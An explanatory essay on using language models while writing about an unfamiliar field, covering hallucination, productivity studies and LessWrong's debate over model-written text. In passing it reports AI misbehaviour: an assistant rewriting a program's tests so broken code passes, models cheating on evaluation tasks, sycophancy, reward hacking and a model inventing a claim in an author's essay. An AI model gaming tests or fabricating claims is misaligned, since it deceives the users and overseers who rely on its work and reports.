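# Writing about a field you are still learning with a language model: benefits, hazards and the problem of checking facts

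## What a newcomer asks of a language model, and why checking is hard

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Most people encounter one as a chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that replies to typed requests. Newcomers, meaning people who write about a field while still learning it, ask these assistants to explain ideas, suggest reading, criticize drafts and often write the prose itself. Writers and forum moderators disagree about how much newcomers should rely on them. Much of the disagreement arises because newcomers are badly placed to notice when an assistant is wrong, and the way assistants produce text makes errors harder to notice.

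### How a chat assistant produces text

Developers build an assistant in stages. During pre-training, a program works through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), much of it from the web, and predicts each next token. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the program's numerical settings to make the actual next token more probable. The finished program assigns a probability to every possible next token. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers without a technical background, uses the example of "The study found that", after which a model might give "participants" a probability of 8 per cent, "women" 6 per cent and thousands of other tokens smaller amounts. To write, the program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers.

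At this stage the program continues text and does not answer questions. If someone asks it for the capital of France, it may produce more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy, because in the training text one quiz question usually follows another (Verma, 2026, *What Broke & Why*).

Further training turns this "base model" into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several responses to the same request, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Usually a second program, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences and scores the responses. Developers also use tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers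 or code that must pass tests. A computer can't mark an explanatory essay in this way, so training for essays relies more on preferences.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes that human feedback still plays a central part in training language models, although developers now add much else to it. People who rate answers often favour confident, fluent ones over hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so training can reward an assured tone where admitting ignorance would be more accurate. Ratings can also favour agreement with the user over accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy.

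Many assistants can also search the web. The model produces a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, and the software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is continuing. This gives the assistant access to recent facts and real pages. But the model still generates its summary of a page token by token, and the summary can differ from what is on the page.

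### Why a falsehood reads as well as a truth

Pre-training text carries no labels that mark statements as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the model gets only examples of fluent language, from which it can learn whatever follows a pattern. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday does not. A model that has not learned the date can still produce one, and a wrong date has the same form as the right one. A false or baseless statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a "hallucination".

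Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article, make the argument exact. They set a base model a sorting task: given a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors, label each one. The model's own probabilities do the labelling, and any statement above a certain threshold counts as valid. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

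error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which is tiny for a birthday because 364 dates are wrong. The term δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and ordinary pre-training keeps it small. Roughly, a program that wrote only valid statements could also be used to tell valid statements from invalid ones, so if they can't be told apart, the program must sometimes write invalid ones. This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. The result gives a rule of thumb for facts without a pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

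The bound would not apply to a model that answered "I don't know", and later training could in principle teach a model to do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most of them give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess. The analysis also covers models with web search.

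References to the literature are like birthdays in that their form (for a reference, surnames, a year and a title) recurs millions of times in the training text, while the fact that two particular people wrote a particular little-read paper may appear only once. Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title, along with a university and a year.

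Fluency, meaning how smooth and assured a text reads, is a poor guide to whether a given sentence from a language model is true. It is a somewhat better guide with human writers, because people out of their depth tend to hesitate or misuse the vocabulary. In *Creator, or proof reader ?*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, viro (2024) argues that people correcting model text can therefore no longer rely on the feeling that something "sounds wrong" to find the likely errors. This point holds even though viro exaggerates in calling such text random. Large models seldom err on facts that many sources repeat, and how often they err elsewhere has to be measured.

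### Kinds of help, from explaining to writing

*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of research on language models in education, reports that students use assistants to clarify concepts, paraphrase difficult texts, brainstorm essay ideas and generate whole assignments. These requests differ in how much of the writer's work they replace. For example, a newcomer who has been reading about AI safety for three weeks might want to publish an 800-word explainer of reward hacking, a standard topic in the field. They could ask for any of the following.

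| Kind of help | A typical request | What the newcomer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a concept | What does "reward hacking" mean? | Read, plan and write the piece |
| Finding sources | Which papers should I cite? | Read them and decide what they show |
| Criticising a draft | What is weak in this argument? | Judge the criticism and rewrite |
| Tidying sentences | Make this paragraph clearer. | See that the meaning has survived |
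| Drafting paragraphs | Write a paragraph on why this matters. | Plan the piece, edit and join the parts |
| Writing the whole | Write 800 words on reward hacking. | Choose the topic and read the result |

The order reflects how much the model replaces the writer, not how much harm it can do. A newcomer who asks for an explanation still writes all the prose, but if the explanation is wrong, they will repeat the error in good faith. Tidying often does harm too, though it looks harmless. When the discussion forum LessWrong revised its rules on model-written text in 2026, its moderators warned that models asked to edit often rephrase, add qualifiers and swap words in ways that change the meaning, and that writers easily miss the change. A specialist may notice that "can" has become "will", but a newcomer may well think the new sentence is better.

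### The reward-hacking explainer

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system in training finds an effective way to earn reward that its designers did not intend. In a well-known case from DeepMind (2020), researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The system learned to flip the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking anything. The fault in that case was in the reward, but it can also be a bug or gap in the training environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats these as two overlapping categories. A language model may learn to write long explanations because the reward model associates length with quality, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions.

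The newcomer has used a model for several of the jobs in the table. The finished draft is clear and well organised, but it contains four faults.

One is a fabricated reference, a citation to a paper that does not exist. When asked for sources, the model gave a study of reward hacking in warehouse robots, with two authors, a year and a conference.

A model can also misreport a real paper. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares a proxy, the reward that designers actually use, with the true reward, which captures what they care about. A proxy is "unhackable" if raising the expected score on the proxy can never lower the expected score on the true reward. If the proxy is hackable, some change in behaviour improves one score and worsens the other. Suppose a newcomer writes that training on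 an imperfect reward can make a system worse at its real task, and the model, in tidying the sentence, changes it to say that Skalse and colleagues proved it always does. This is an unsupported citation, because the paper exists but does not support the new claim.

The draft also uses a term in the wrong sense. The newcomer defines reward hacking as something that happens in training, then applies the term to a finished assistant that was asked to repair a program and rewrote the program's tests so that the broken code would pass. The newcomer writes that the assistant did this "to collect its reward", but it was no longer in training and had no reward to collect. Even specialists use the term inconsistently. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post about the rival meanings, includes one definition under which nobody can diagnose reward hacking from behaviour alone, because the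 term describes how a model's behaviour relates to the reward that trained it. A comment under the post quotes a footnote by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR uses the term more loosely, for any cheating on a task, but adds that a model gets no reward for its score on METR's tests and that the cheating is evidence of what the model learned earlier. The newcomer switched from the training sense to the looser one and wrongly concluded that the assistant cheated to get a reward.

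Finally, the draft leaves out an objection that every specialist knows. The newcomer writes as if trained systems want reward, which Alex Turner disputed in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. A later post, *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, quotes Turner's claim that reward shapes a system's habits of thought during training, but that this will not make the system value reward for its own sake. For example, a robot arm that flips a block has learned to flip blocks, but it may not be seeking reward. Specialists still argue about this, and Turner returned to it in *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*. An explainer may take either side, but omitting the dispute would mislead readers about what the field has settled.

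### The fact-checking problem

Judging whether a statement about reward hacking is true takes some knowledge of reward hacking, which the newcomer is writing the explainer to acquire. A specialist catches errors largely because they contradict things he or she already knows, and a newcomer knows little that an error could contradict. Surprise is not much help as a warning either, because after three weeks of reading, true claims about a field can seem as strange as false ones. TsviBT's essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) argues that anyone who finds surprising material in model text, and has not thoroughly investigated it, does not know it well enough to post it. That advice is sensible for someone who can tell what is surprising.

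Looking things up gets round part of the problem, because some claims have a record outside the newcomer's head that settles them. The invented paper is the easiest case. The newcomer searches for the title and the authors and finds nothing, and needs no understanding of reward hacking to do it. (A failed search is not quite proof, since catalogues have gaps, but it is reason enough to cut the reference.)

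The misreported paper takes more work to check. A search confirms that it exists, and a hasty checker stops there. A newcomer who opens the abstract reads in the first sentence that optimising an imperfect proxy "leads to poor performance", which looks like confirmation. The correction is in the next sentence, in the words "can never decrease", but the newcomer has to see that defining what can happen doesn't prove that it always happens. Looking the paper up will expose the error if the newcomer reads carefully and can follow a definition.

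The newcomer has no reason to look up the misused term, "reward hacking", because it is the title of the piece and the phrase they feel surest of. The relevant pages are easy to find, but anyone who read them would see respectable writers using the term in both senses. The reader would still have to work out that the piece is mistaken because it shifts between the two senses and assumes a reward that was never offered.

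Someone could verify every sentence in the draft and never find Turner's objection, because no sentence mentions it. A newcomer might think to search for criticisms of the idea and might come across the essay, but the search results would not show which criticism specialists expect to see answered, or whether a more important one was still missing. In 2025 LessWrong suggested a minimum of one minute for every fifty words. That comes to sixteen minutes for this draft, which is enough to expose the invented paper but far too little to learn what a field argues about.

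Writers disagree about what a newcomer should do. Some think newcomers should use models freely, because explanation and criticism on demand speed up learning and improve arguments. One commenter on LessWrong's 2025 policy expected that a critical conversation with a model would lead weak writers to publish something much better, or nothing. Others, including TsviBT, think people should write every sentence themselves, because readers want testimony, meaning a statement of what the author believes, made on the author's own authority. A third view, which LessWrong's 2025 policy applied to its established users, is that writers may use a model's help if they publish only what they have verified and understood, and vouch to readers for its truth.

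## The case for learning and writing with a model

Defenders of writing with a model rarely set out their whole argument in one place. The argument below combines points from their essays and forum comments with findings from relevant workplace studies.

1. Newcomers get stuck because they lack the vocabulary, don't know what to read and have nobody to ask.
2. A model answers their questions, at their level, at any hour.
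3. Criticism before publication improves a draft, or persuades the writer to drop it.
4. Less skilled people gain most from these tools.
5. Models now know more than a newcomer does, so newcomers who refuse their help make errors that a model would have prevented.

Defenders conclude that newcomers should use models at every stage, including drafting. They promise a better text, a text finished sooner and a writer who knows more, and often treat these as a single benefit, but a newcomer can get some of these benefits without the others. A newcomer who asks a model for 800 words on reward hacking will have a text almost at once, and it may be good, but the newcomer may understand reward hacking no better than before.

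### Getting started in a field

Stafiniak (2026), in *In Defense of Writing With an LLM*, describes the obstacles facing a writer with a full-time job: the blank page, the half-remembered passage that takes a long time to find, and the afternoon lost looking for the right sentence. Stafiniak writes philosophy articles with Claude, which shares this essay's byline, and argues that for many people the choice is "between AI-written and unwritten". Newcomers to a field may also not know where to start or whom to ask. Someone three weeks into AI safety can meet "proxy", "policy" and "reward model" in one paragraph without knowing which to look up first.

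A chat assistant will explain all three terms in everyday words, and try again if the first explanation fails. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tested this way of learning with 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them undergraduates. The students spent at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use textbooks, videos, classmates and anything else except language models. In the exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group averaged 56 per cent and the other group 48 per cent. Anand and Idan suggest that students with ChatGPT could keep steering the material towards whatever confused them. The comparison leaves out students who quit, 9 with ChatGPT and 20 without, so the groups that sat the exam may have differed in other ways besides their study aids.

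But people who don't know a field don't know what to ask about it. In an exploratory analysis, the students who knew least at the start gained no clear advantage from ChatGPT. Anand and Idan also gave some novices a list of essential topics in a sensible order. They scored 45 per cent, against 38 per cent for novices with ChatGPT alone, though the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

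One reply is that the model can generate some of the questions. A commenter under *A Thoughtful Defense of AI Writing*, a LessWrong post from September 2025, recommends prompting the model for questions that the writer then answers about the argument and what the piece needs. This works for people who already have an argument, but a newcomer without one needs the list of topics, which the researchers supplied in the experiment.

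### Criticism before publication

James Miller, a professor of economics at Smith College, has come to rely on AI for writing since he had a stroke. In January 2026 he published an AI-assisted essay on LessWrong that gave historical analogies for thirteen risks from superintelligent AI. It earned 156 karma, the site's voting score. LessWrong automatically rejected a later essay, arguing that AI will destroy most jobs, because it contained AI-written text. A moderator explained that such text was welcome inside a labelled block.

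In the discussion that followed, Miller posted ChatGPT's description of how Miller works with it, in which Miller asks for objections and weak points, then revises the text until it withstands them. A model's account of its user's habits is weak evidence of what the user does. One commenter had been "blown away" by the January essay and doubted that Miller could have written it alone. He or she thought models could be nearly as good as a human expert at checking a writer's thinking, and better than a non-expert. But the writer has to ask for varied objections of the kind the intended readers would raise, and then judge which ones are sound.

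Judging a model's objections is the hard part for a newcomer. An economist can usually tell a serious objection to an argument about jobs from a silly one. If the newcomer writing the reward-hacking explainer asks a model for ten objections, the one from Alex Turner that the explainer lacks could well be among them. That would be a real gain, but the newcomer would still have to pick it out.

The same commenter disliked one item in ChatGPT's description, starting from a thesis and having the model come up with arguments for it. The commenter called this "asking for sycophancy" and advised writers to seek criticism before they invest in a thesis. Stafiniak goes further, conceding that the model tends to develop even a carefully considered thesis in directions the writer finds gratifying, and does not claim to have solved this problem.

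### Who gains most

Two studies of early models provided the first evidence that less skilled people gain most. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Between the tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used it. The group without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. The group with access took 11 minutes less, and its grades were 0.45 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). Weaker writers improved most. The correlation between a person's first and second grades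 was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it.

Weak and strong writers ended up close together largely because they were handing in ChatGPT's work. A third of the group with access reported submitting its first output unedited, and most of the others changed little. Those who spent longer editing got no better grades, and people who used ChatGPT scored no higher than the raw ChatGPT text that Noy and Zhang gave the graders. Noy and Zhang also acknowledge that the tasks did not require precise factual accuracy, which an explainer needs.

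*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents for a large software company that was introducing an assistant in stages. The assistant, built on GPT-3, suggested replies during chats, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with access resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained 30 per cent, while the most skilled gained little and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

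Newer models have produced similar results on similar tasks. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from late 2025 in which 1,174 adults in Argentina received an email from an imaginary boss. They had to work out from several sources what had gone wrong in a business, then write a reply proposing a solution. Without AI, the more educated group outscored the less educated by 0.548 standard deviations. With an assistant based on GPT-4.1, the gap was 0.139, about a quarter as large.

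Other research has found the reverse. Cruces and colleagues cite an experiment by Otis and colleagues that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs business advice from AI, after which the stronger businesses did better and the weaker ones did worse. They also cite Daniotti and colleagues, who studied more than 160,000 software developers and found that the gains went mainly to experienced ones.

*Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials, offers an explanation that fits much of this evidence. Weaker users catch up when the tool supplies expertise they lack, or when its output on the task is reliably good. The support assistant had learned from the chats of successful agents. Weaker users fail to catch up, or fall behind, when they must judge which advice to accept. A newcomer writing about AI safety has to make that judgment, so the gains on press releases may not carry over.

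An experiment at IG, a British financial technology company, comes closer to the newcomer's position. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) examined whether AI lets people do the work of another occupation, using the task of writing articles for the company's website. Fortune (2026) describes the participants as web analysts who regularly write such articles, marketers in related jobs, and data scientists and software developers whose work is unrelated to writing. According to Business Report's *The ‘AI wall’ is real, and it’s limiting what workers can do*, marketers with AI nearly matched the regular writers at developing ideas. Expertise still mattered in writing the articles, and the people furthest from the field gained little.

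Defenders can answer that people can learn to use a model well. Anand and Idan found that students' gains from ChatGPT depended on how well the students could question it and filter and check its answers, not on their grades or prior knowledge. (The finding needs some caution, because the paper describes the measure of this skill once as a self-assessment and once as inferred from behaviour.) JustisMills, who wrote *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, the post that Stafiniak's essay answers, argues, however, that people who use models badly don't know it. Mills compares writing with models to cave diving, in that it is safer to tell everyone not to do it and let the few experts ignore the advice. Anand and Idan's results give Mills some support, since students' preference for learning with models correlated only weakly with their skill (0.26).

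### Facts from the writer, prose from the model

The claim that models know more than newcomers is strongest when it is about omissions. If the newcomer had written the reward-hacking explainer without a model, it would have contained no invented paper. But the newcomer might still have left out Turner's objection and misused the central term, and asking a model could have revealed either problem. A fair comparison has to count the mistakes newcomers make when working alone.

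Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel defended a bolder version of this case on LessWrong after publishing *NATO is dangerously unaware that its military edge is slipping*, which argues that Western armies have failed to adapt to cheap drones. Gietelink Oldenziel, an "amateur military buff" who had followed the subject for several years, drafted every technical point by hand and had Claude help write the prose. The post of about a thousand words took at least three hours. Gietelink Oldenziel answered a critic of the practice with "Why walk when you can bike?" and maintained that models already outdo most people in most domains, so even facts supplied by a model would not have lowered the post's quality if they had been checked carefully.

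A LessWrong moderator agreed that models are good at facts but objected to the prose. In the moderator's experience, a model that turns a draft into prose adds many "facts" of its own. It also supplies the qualifiers, so readers of the NATO post could not tell whether phrases such as "dangerously obsolete" reflected the author's confidence or came from Claude.

Several commenters thought the post overstated its case. One, who works at the Pentagon, wrote that drones are a huge focus there. Another listed mistakes, such as calling the drones that Houthi rebels used against the US Navy low-cost when many cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Other readers largely agreed with the post, and the moderator found it useful. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that the author had understood and verified the content as far as possible, and that the post had drawn plenty of discussion of its substance. If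 the facts came from the handwritten draft, Claude did not introduce the disputed ones, but they remained after hours of work with it.

Stafiniak's essay contains a small example of a fact that Claude added. The postscript opens with the claim that a friend read a draft and challenged the authors. Stafiniak inserted a note there to explain that Claude had jumped to conclusions and the friend had never seen the article. Stafiniak could catch this at once because it concerned a personal friend, but newcomers don't have that advantage when checking a claim about reward hacking.

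Some defenders see nothing new in this kind of help. Daniel Kodsi, editor of the *Philosophers' Magazine*, argues that writers have always relied on teachers, editors and style guides. Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* quotes his argument in order to dispute it. The writer Abi Awomosu judges such work by whether the writer's own perspective and critical thinking shaped the core of the analysis, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *If It's Good Writing, So What if They Used AI?* (2026). The NATO post does well by that test, but a newcomer who has no analysis yet could easily fail it.

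*A Thoughtful Defense of AI Writing* argues that readers should reject bad writing because it is bad, whoever or whatever produced it, and should not reject good writing because they suspect AI wrote it. This is a narrower case than the title suggests, and the author avoids AI text "like poison" when writing and used none in the post.

### A better text or a better-informed writer

People who write in a second language perhaps have the clearest case for using a model to improve their text, since they may know exactly what they think and lack only the English. A commenter under *A Thoughtful Defense of AI Writing* distrusts AI prose in general but makes an exception for them, because the worth of a translated piece depends almost entirely on the original. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the support assistant made agents' English more fluent, especially among agents outside the United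 States. Miller and Stafiniak use models to finish work that illness or a job would otherwise prevent. But Miller, Stafiniak and Gietelink Oldenziel all knew a good deal about their subjects before they asked a model for prose. For newcomers, who don't have that knowledge, it matters most whether they know more after using a model.

Some evidence suggests that people can learn from working with a model. When technical faults cut off the support assistant, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. The gain was largest among those who had followed its suggestions most closely.

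Cruces and colleagues took away the AI assistant straight after the task, then asked everyone to explain the root cause of the business problem and recall details. Among the less educated, people who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, compared with 1.242 on the task itself. The scores come from different tests, but they suggest that AI improved the texts far more than the writers' understanding. The test also took place only minutes after the task, so it doesn't measure how much people would remember a month later.

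How much people learned seems to have depended on effort. People who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies whether or not they worked hard, but only those who also worked hard did much better once the assistant was removed. Participants chose how hard to work, so the harder workers may have differed in other ways. Still, if effort produces the learning, newcomers who use a model to finish sooner give up some of it.

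## The case for writing every sentence yourself

A newcomer who finishes sooner by learning less is worse off for it. People who want newcomers to write every sentence themselves think readers are worse off too. TsviBT makes the fullest case for this in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, the essay that informed LessWrong's 2026 rules.

### The testimony argument

TsviBT argues in four steps.

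1. Readers want more than words. They want to engage with the thinking of whoever produced the words.
2. As of 2025, model text has no such thinking behind it.
3. Model text therefore can't do for readers what a person's text does.
4. So people should not share it as though someone had written it, and readers would be unwise to read it on those terms.

According to TsviBT, a person who asserts something also implies that the claim is relevant, that it represents their real view, that they reached the view in a way that usually leads to true beliefs, and that they will answer questions about it. Readers need these assurances because they can't easily verify most of what they read. They remember who has been right about what, and they try to trace claims to their origin. In the essay's example, David thinks Alice should be ostracised because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat.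 If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David has only one witness.

Text written by a language model makes claims harder to trace to their source. If two newcomers publish explainers of reward hacking that repeat a claim from the same assistant, someone who reads both will probably take the second as confirmation of the first. TsviBT worries that such unsourced claims pass for consensus.

The essay's second step, that no mind behind the text investigates, corrects itself or gathers new information, is the most disputed. Commenters replied that models could already do these things within a single task, for example by looking up a niche topic or fixing their own code. TsviBT answered that the essay meant deeper investigation that creates new concepts, but this distinction has become harder to rely on as models have improved. Some philosophers go further than TsviBT. *The Outputs of LLMs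 Are Meaningless* argues that what words mean on a given occasion depends on what the speaker intends, and concludes that a model's words mean nothing. The paper also accepts that these outputs are useful, so a newcomer could agree with it and still use them.

### The argument without the claim about minds

LessWrong's moderators think the conclusion holds even if the second step fails. The moderator who chose to feature the essay disagreed with its stronger claims about what models lack, but didn't think the rest depended on them. According to LessWrong's 2026 announcement, it is enough that someone else produced the text, because readers take a post as a guide to what its author believes. In its example, a reader asks an author why they are so confident about a claim, and the author has to admit that they didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, aren't that confident. A commenter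 under TsviBT's essay pointed out that the same could happen with a human ghostwriter. But ghostwriters cost far more than tokens, so the problem was rare.

This version of the objection no longer depends on how good models are. But it applies only when the text doesn't match its author's beliefs, and a careful author might be able to fix that. Neel Nanda, who writes about AI interpretability, dictates a rough draft, has Gemini turn it into prose using samples of Nanda's earlier writing as a guide, and then edits the result. Nanda asked whether it would be enough to tell readers that the author stands by such a post as fully as by one written without a model. A LessWrong moderator replied that people can't be trusted to make that judgment, and that even well-regarded users get it wrong too often. The moderators had no complaint about Nanda's own posts.

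Another writer in the discussion supplied some evidence for the moderator's doubts, apparently without meaning to. The writer had dictated most of a long series of posts for Claude to clean up, and had not noticed it adding or dropping any points. Later the writer reread the transcripts, found them "basically useless" and started rewriting everything by hand. The writer mostly blamed the dictation, which had not been detailed enough to explain complicated concepts, but Claude's tidy prose had apparently made that hard to see.

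Statements about the author are the clearest cases of mismatch. If a model writes "I was surprised by this result", it has made up an experience. A moderator argued that editing usually can't turn such a passage back into testimony. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, personally writes every opinion and every sentence containing "I", but lets models draft software documentation. Even there, Willison cuts sentences such as one saying that a feature is designed to make code easier to maintain, because the model invented the reason. Such a sentence is a claim about what someone was thinking, even without an "I". Similarly, if an explainer of reward hacking says "The most important objection is Turner's", readers will assume that the author has weighed the objections.

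One moderator, who partly dissented from colleagues, was less concerned about false "I" statements than about "implicit vouching". In this moderator's view, an author who publishes a sentence vouches that it is interesting and worth adding to the conversation, whether it states an opinion or a plain fact. Newcomers may not know what people in the field have already heard many times, and writing every sentence themselves doesn't fix that. But each sentence then takes effort, which gives them a reason to leave out the ones that don't matter.

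### Composing a sentence as a test of understanding

TsviBT reports that writing always brings new thoughts, and compares publishing model text to making a video of an AI lookalike exercising. In *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, the editor Justis Mills argues that when people write about something they don't understand, the writing is a mess until they sort out the idea. The mess is useful because writers can see from it where the trouble is.

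Mills gives an example from revising an academic paper after review. Mills gave Claude the paper and the reviewers' comments and asked for a new abstract. The result looked good, but Mills rewrote it from scratch anyway, and found that Claude's version had included unnecessary material and stressed unimportant points. Mills then showed the rewritten abstract to Claude, which raised two small points, and Mills fixed one of them. Mills had only skimmed Claude's version, so a slow, critical reading might have exposed the same faults, but people who use a model to save time are likely to skim.

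Newcomers can discover what they don't understand by writing explanations themselves. Someone describing how an AI assistant rewrote a program's tests has to finish the sentence "It did this because ...", and may realise that they don't know how. If a language model finishes the sentence for them, they may not notice the gap in their understanding.

A commenter under Mills's essay had the opposite experience, finding that their writing became messier the more they thought about a subject. Someone replied that unclear thinking does lead to unclear writing, but that writing is hard enough to come out unclear even when the thinking is clear. When a draft isn't working, the idea may not be ready yet, and a writer who goes straight to a model for clarity tends to dismiss that possibility. Another commenter suggested that the best sign of understanding is being able to explain something to a novice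 without borrowing anyone else's explanation. By that standard, an explainer is a good exercise for a newcomer who writes it themselves.

The test reveals gaps in understanding better than it reveals errors. The newcomer who misuses "reward hacking" feels sure of the term and could write a clear paragraph containing the mistake. Not everyone thinks best on paper, either. The commenter with the messy drafts had learned more from conversation than from keeping a journal, and worked out what they were asking during the exchange.

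There is also a gap between writing for practice and publishing the result. One commenter observed that exercise is essential for health, but this doesn't mean people should take jobs loading trucks, and predicted that writing by hand would become a "mental gym". A newcomer could write a full draft to find out what they don't understand, then publish a model's version of it. The argument from learning doesn't rule this out, so anyone who objects has to appeal to what readers need. (Whether writing by hand does teach people more is a question for experiments.)

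### Effort as a signal

Readers decide what to read before they know whether it is any good, and clear prose used to help them decide. Mills calls human writing evidence of human thinking and complains that models break this link. Someone with a vague idea can ask Claude to put it into words, find citations and look for flaws. Claude will write clear sentences, present weak sources as authoritative and raise more or less random objections, which the person then adds caveats to address. The finished piece has sources and caveats but no considered central idea.

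When a model helps with the writing, clear prose could become a weaker sign of careful thought. As an invented example, suppose 20 of every 100 drafts are carefully thought out. When people write unaided, 15 of those 20 read clearly, and so do 5 of the other 80. A reader who picks a clear draft then has a 75 per cent chance of getting a carefully thought-out one. If a model makes all 100 read clearly, the chance falls to 20 per cent, even though the number of carefully thought-out drafts has not changed.

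Mills responds by giving up on a text at the first "whiff of LLM smell". Mills accepts that a half-generated piece might contain careful thinking, but doesn't think it's worth checking. TsviBT adds that readers can lose more time in total than the little an author saves, because a slight flaw matters much more once 100 or 1,000 people have read the text. If awkward phrasing delays each of 1,000 readers by ten seconds, together they lose nearly three hours.

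One critic of LessWrong's 2026 rules, who had argued that readers' votes could sort good posts from bad, came to see some merit in this argument. The critic still preferred to measure effort directly, for instance by recording how long an author spent on a draft and how often they changed it. But under that measure, hours spent rearranging a model's sentences would count as much as hours spent thinking.

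Mills also assumes that attentive readers can recognise model prose. A commenter compared this to people who were certain they could hear the difference between MP3s and uncompressed music. They noticed the poor MP3s and took the good ones for uncompressed files, so they never learned they were wrong. Readers who spot only bad model prose will likewise conclude that all model prose is bad. Readers also mistake human prose for a model's, which hurts the writers. One commenter who had typed em dashes for years was dismayed to learn that readers now treat them as a warning sign. Mills told the first commenter, "If you can fool me, we both win." TsviBT's argument applies even to undetected model prose, because its readers are still wrong about whose beliefs they are reading.

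### Three hard cases

TsviBT's essay opens with two people who think in different ways but publish identical texts. The difference can matter even to readers who see only the text. In the comments, TsviBT mentioned the Monty Hall problem, in which a similar hidden difference matters. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens another door and shows that it is empty. If the host knows where the prize is and always opens an empty door, switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. If the host opened a door at random and it happened to be empty, switching wins only half the time. The contestant sees the same thing in both cases, so they have to know how the host chose in order to work out the odds.

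A newcomer's statement that "specialists still argue about this" is good evidence of a dispute if the newcomer has read the arguments, but weaker evidence if they pasted it from a language model and would have pasted the opposite just as readily. How the author arrived at a sentence matters less when readers can check it themselves.

One of TsviBT's critics argues that most writing makes claims about the world, and that their accuracy matters much more than what produced them. If a model wrote a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and then translated it into ordinary prose, the critic would want to read the result and know what the model had contributed. The Lean proof is about as checkable as a text can be, so it doesn't need anyone's reputation to support it. But the computer has not checked the prose, and the translation might drop a condition from the theorem.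 Readers who know Lean can compare the two versions, but other readers need someone to vouch that they match.

Another commenter contrasted a long number that disproves a famous conjecture with a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. Anyone can test the number, so it is still valuable if a model found it, but the accounts are worthless if a model made them up. The reward-hacking explainer falls somewhere between the two, because readers can look up what Skalse and colleagues proved but have to take the author's word for which disputes matter.

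The last case is a writer who lets a model draft the text, reads every sentence and would have changed any that was wrong. TsviBT accepts that such reading can make a text truer if the writer would in fact make the changes, and says that the objection weakens the more the writer alters. TsviBT also thinks that a writer who reads this way will end up changing a lot. A specialist could plausibly correct every wrong sentence, but a newcomer would correct only the errors they recognised. They would therefore leave the misused term in the reward-hacking draft, however carefully they reread it.

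### Insincere people, poor writers and borrowed mistakes

Several commenters thought TsviBT overrated human prose. One said people are themselves "terrible at testimony". Another considered recent models more reliable than most people and would have replaced the whole essay with advice to check dubious sources. TsviBT largely accepted the point about people, and said the essay was mainly about human discourse and used models as the easiest contrast.

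A better reply comes from a discussion on the Swift programming language forum, *[Pitch] Narrowed Any*. Writers are always tempted to win an argument with something convincing that they can't back up. Most people regard this as a form of lying, which keeps them from taking it too far, and those who do it often get caught and face consequences. But someone who pastes in a model's convincing claim may not feel that they are bluffing at all. This view of how writers behave is plausible, but no measurements support it.

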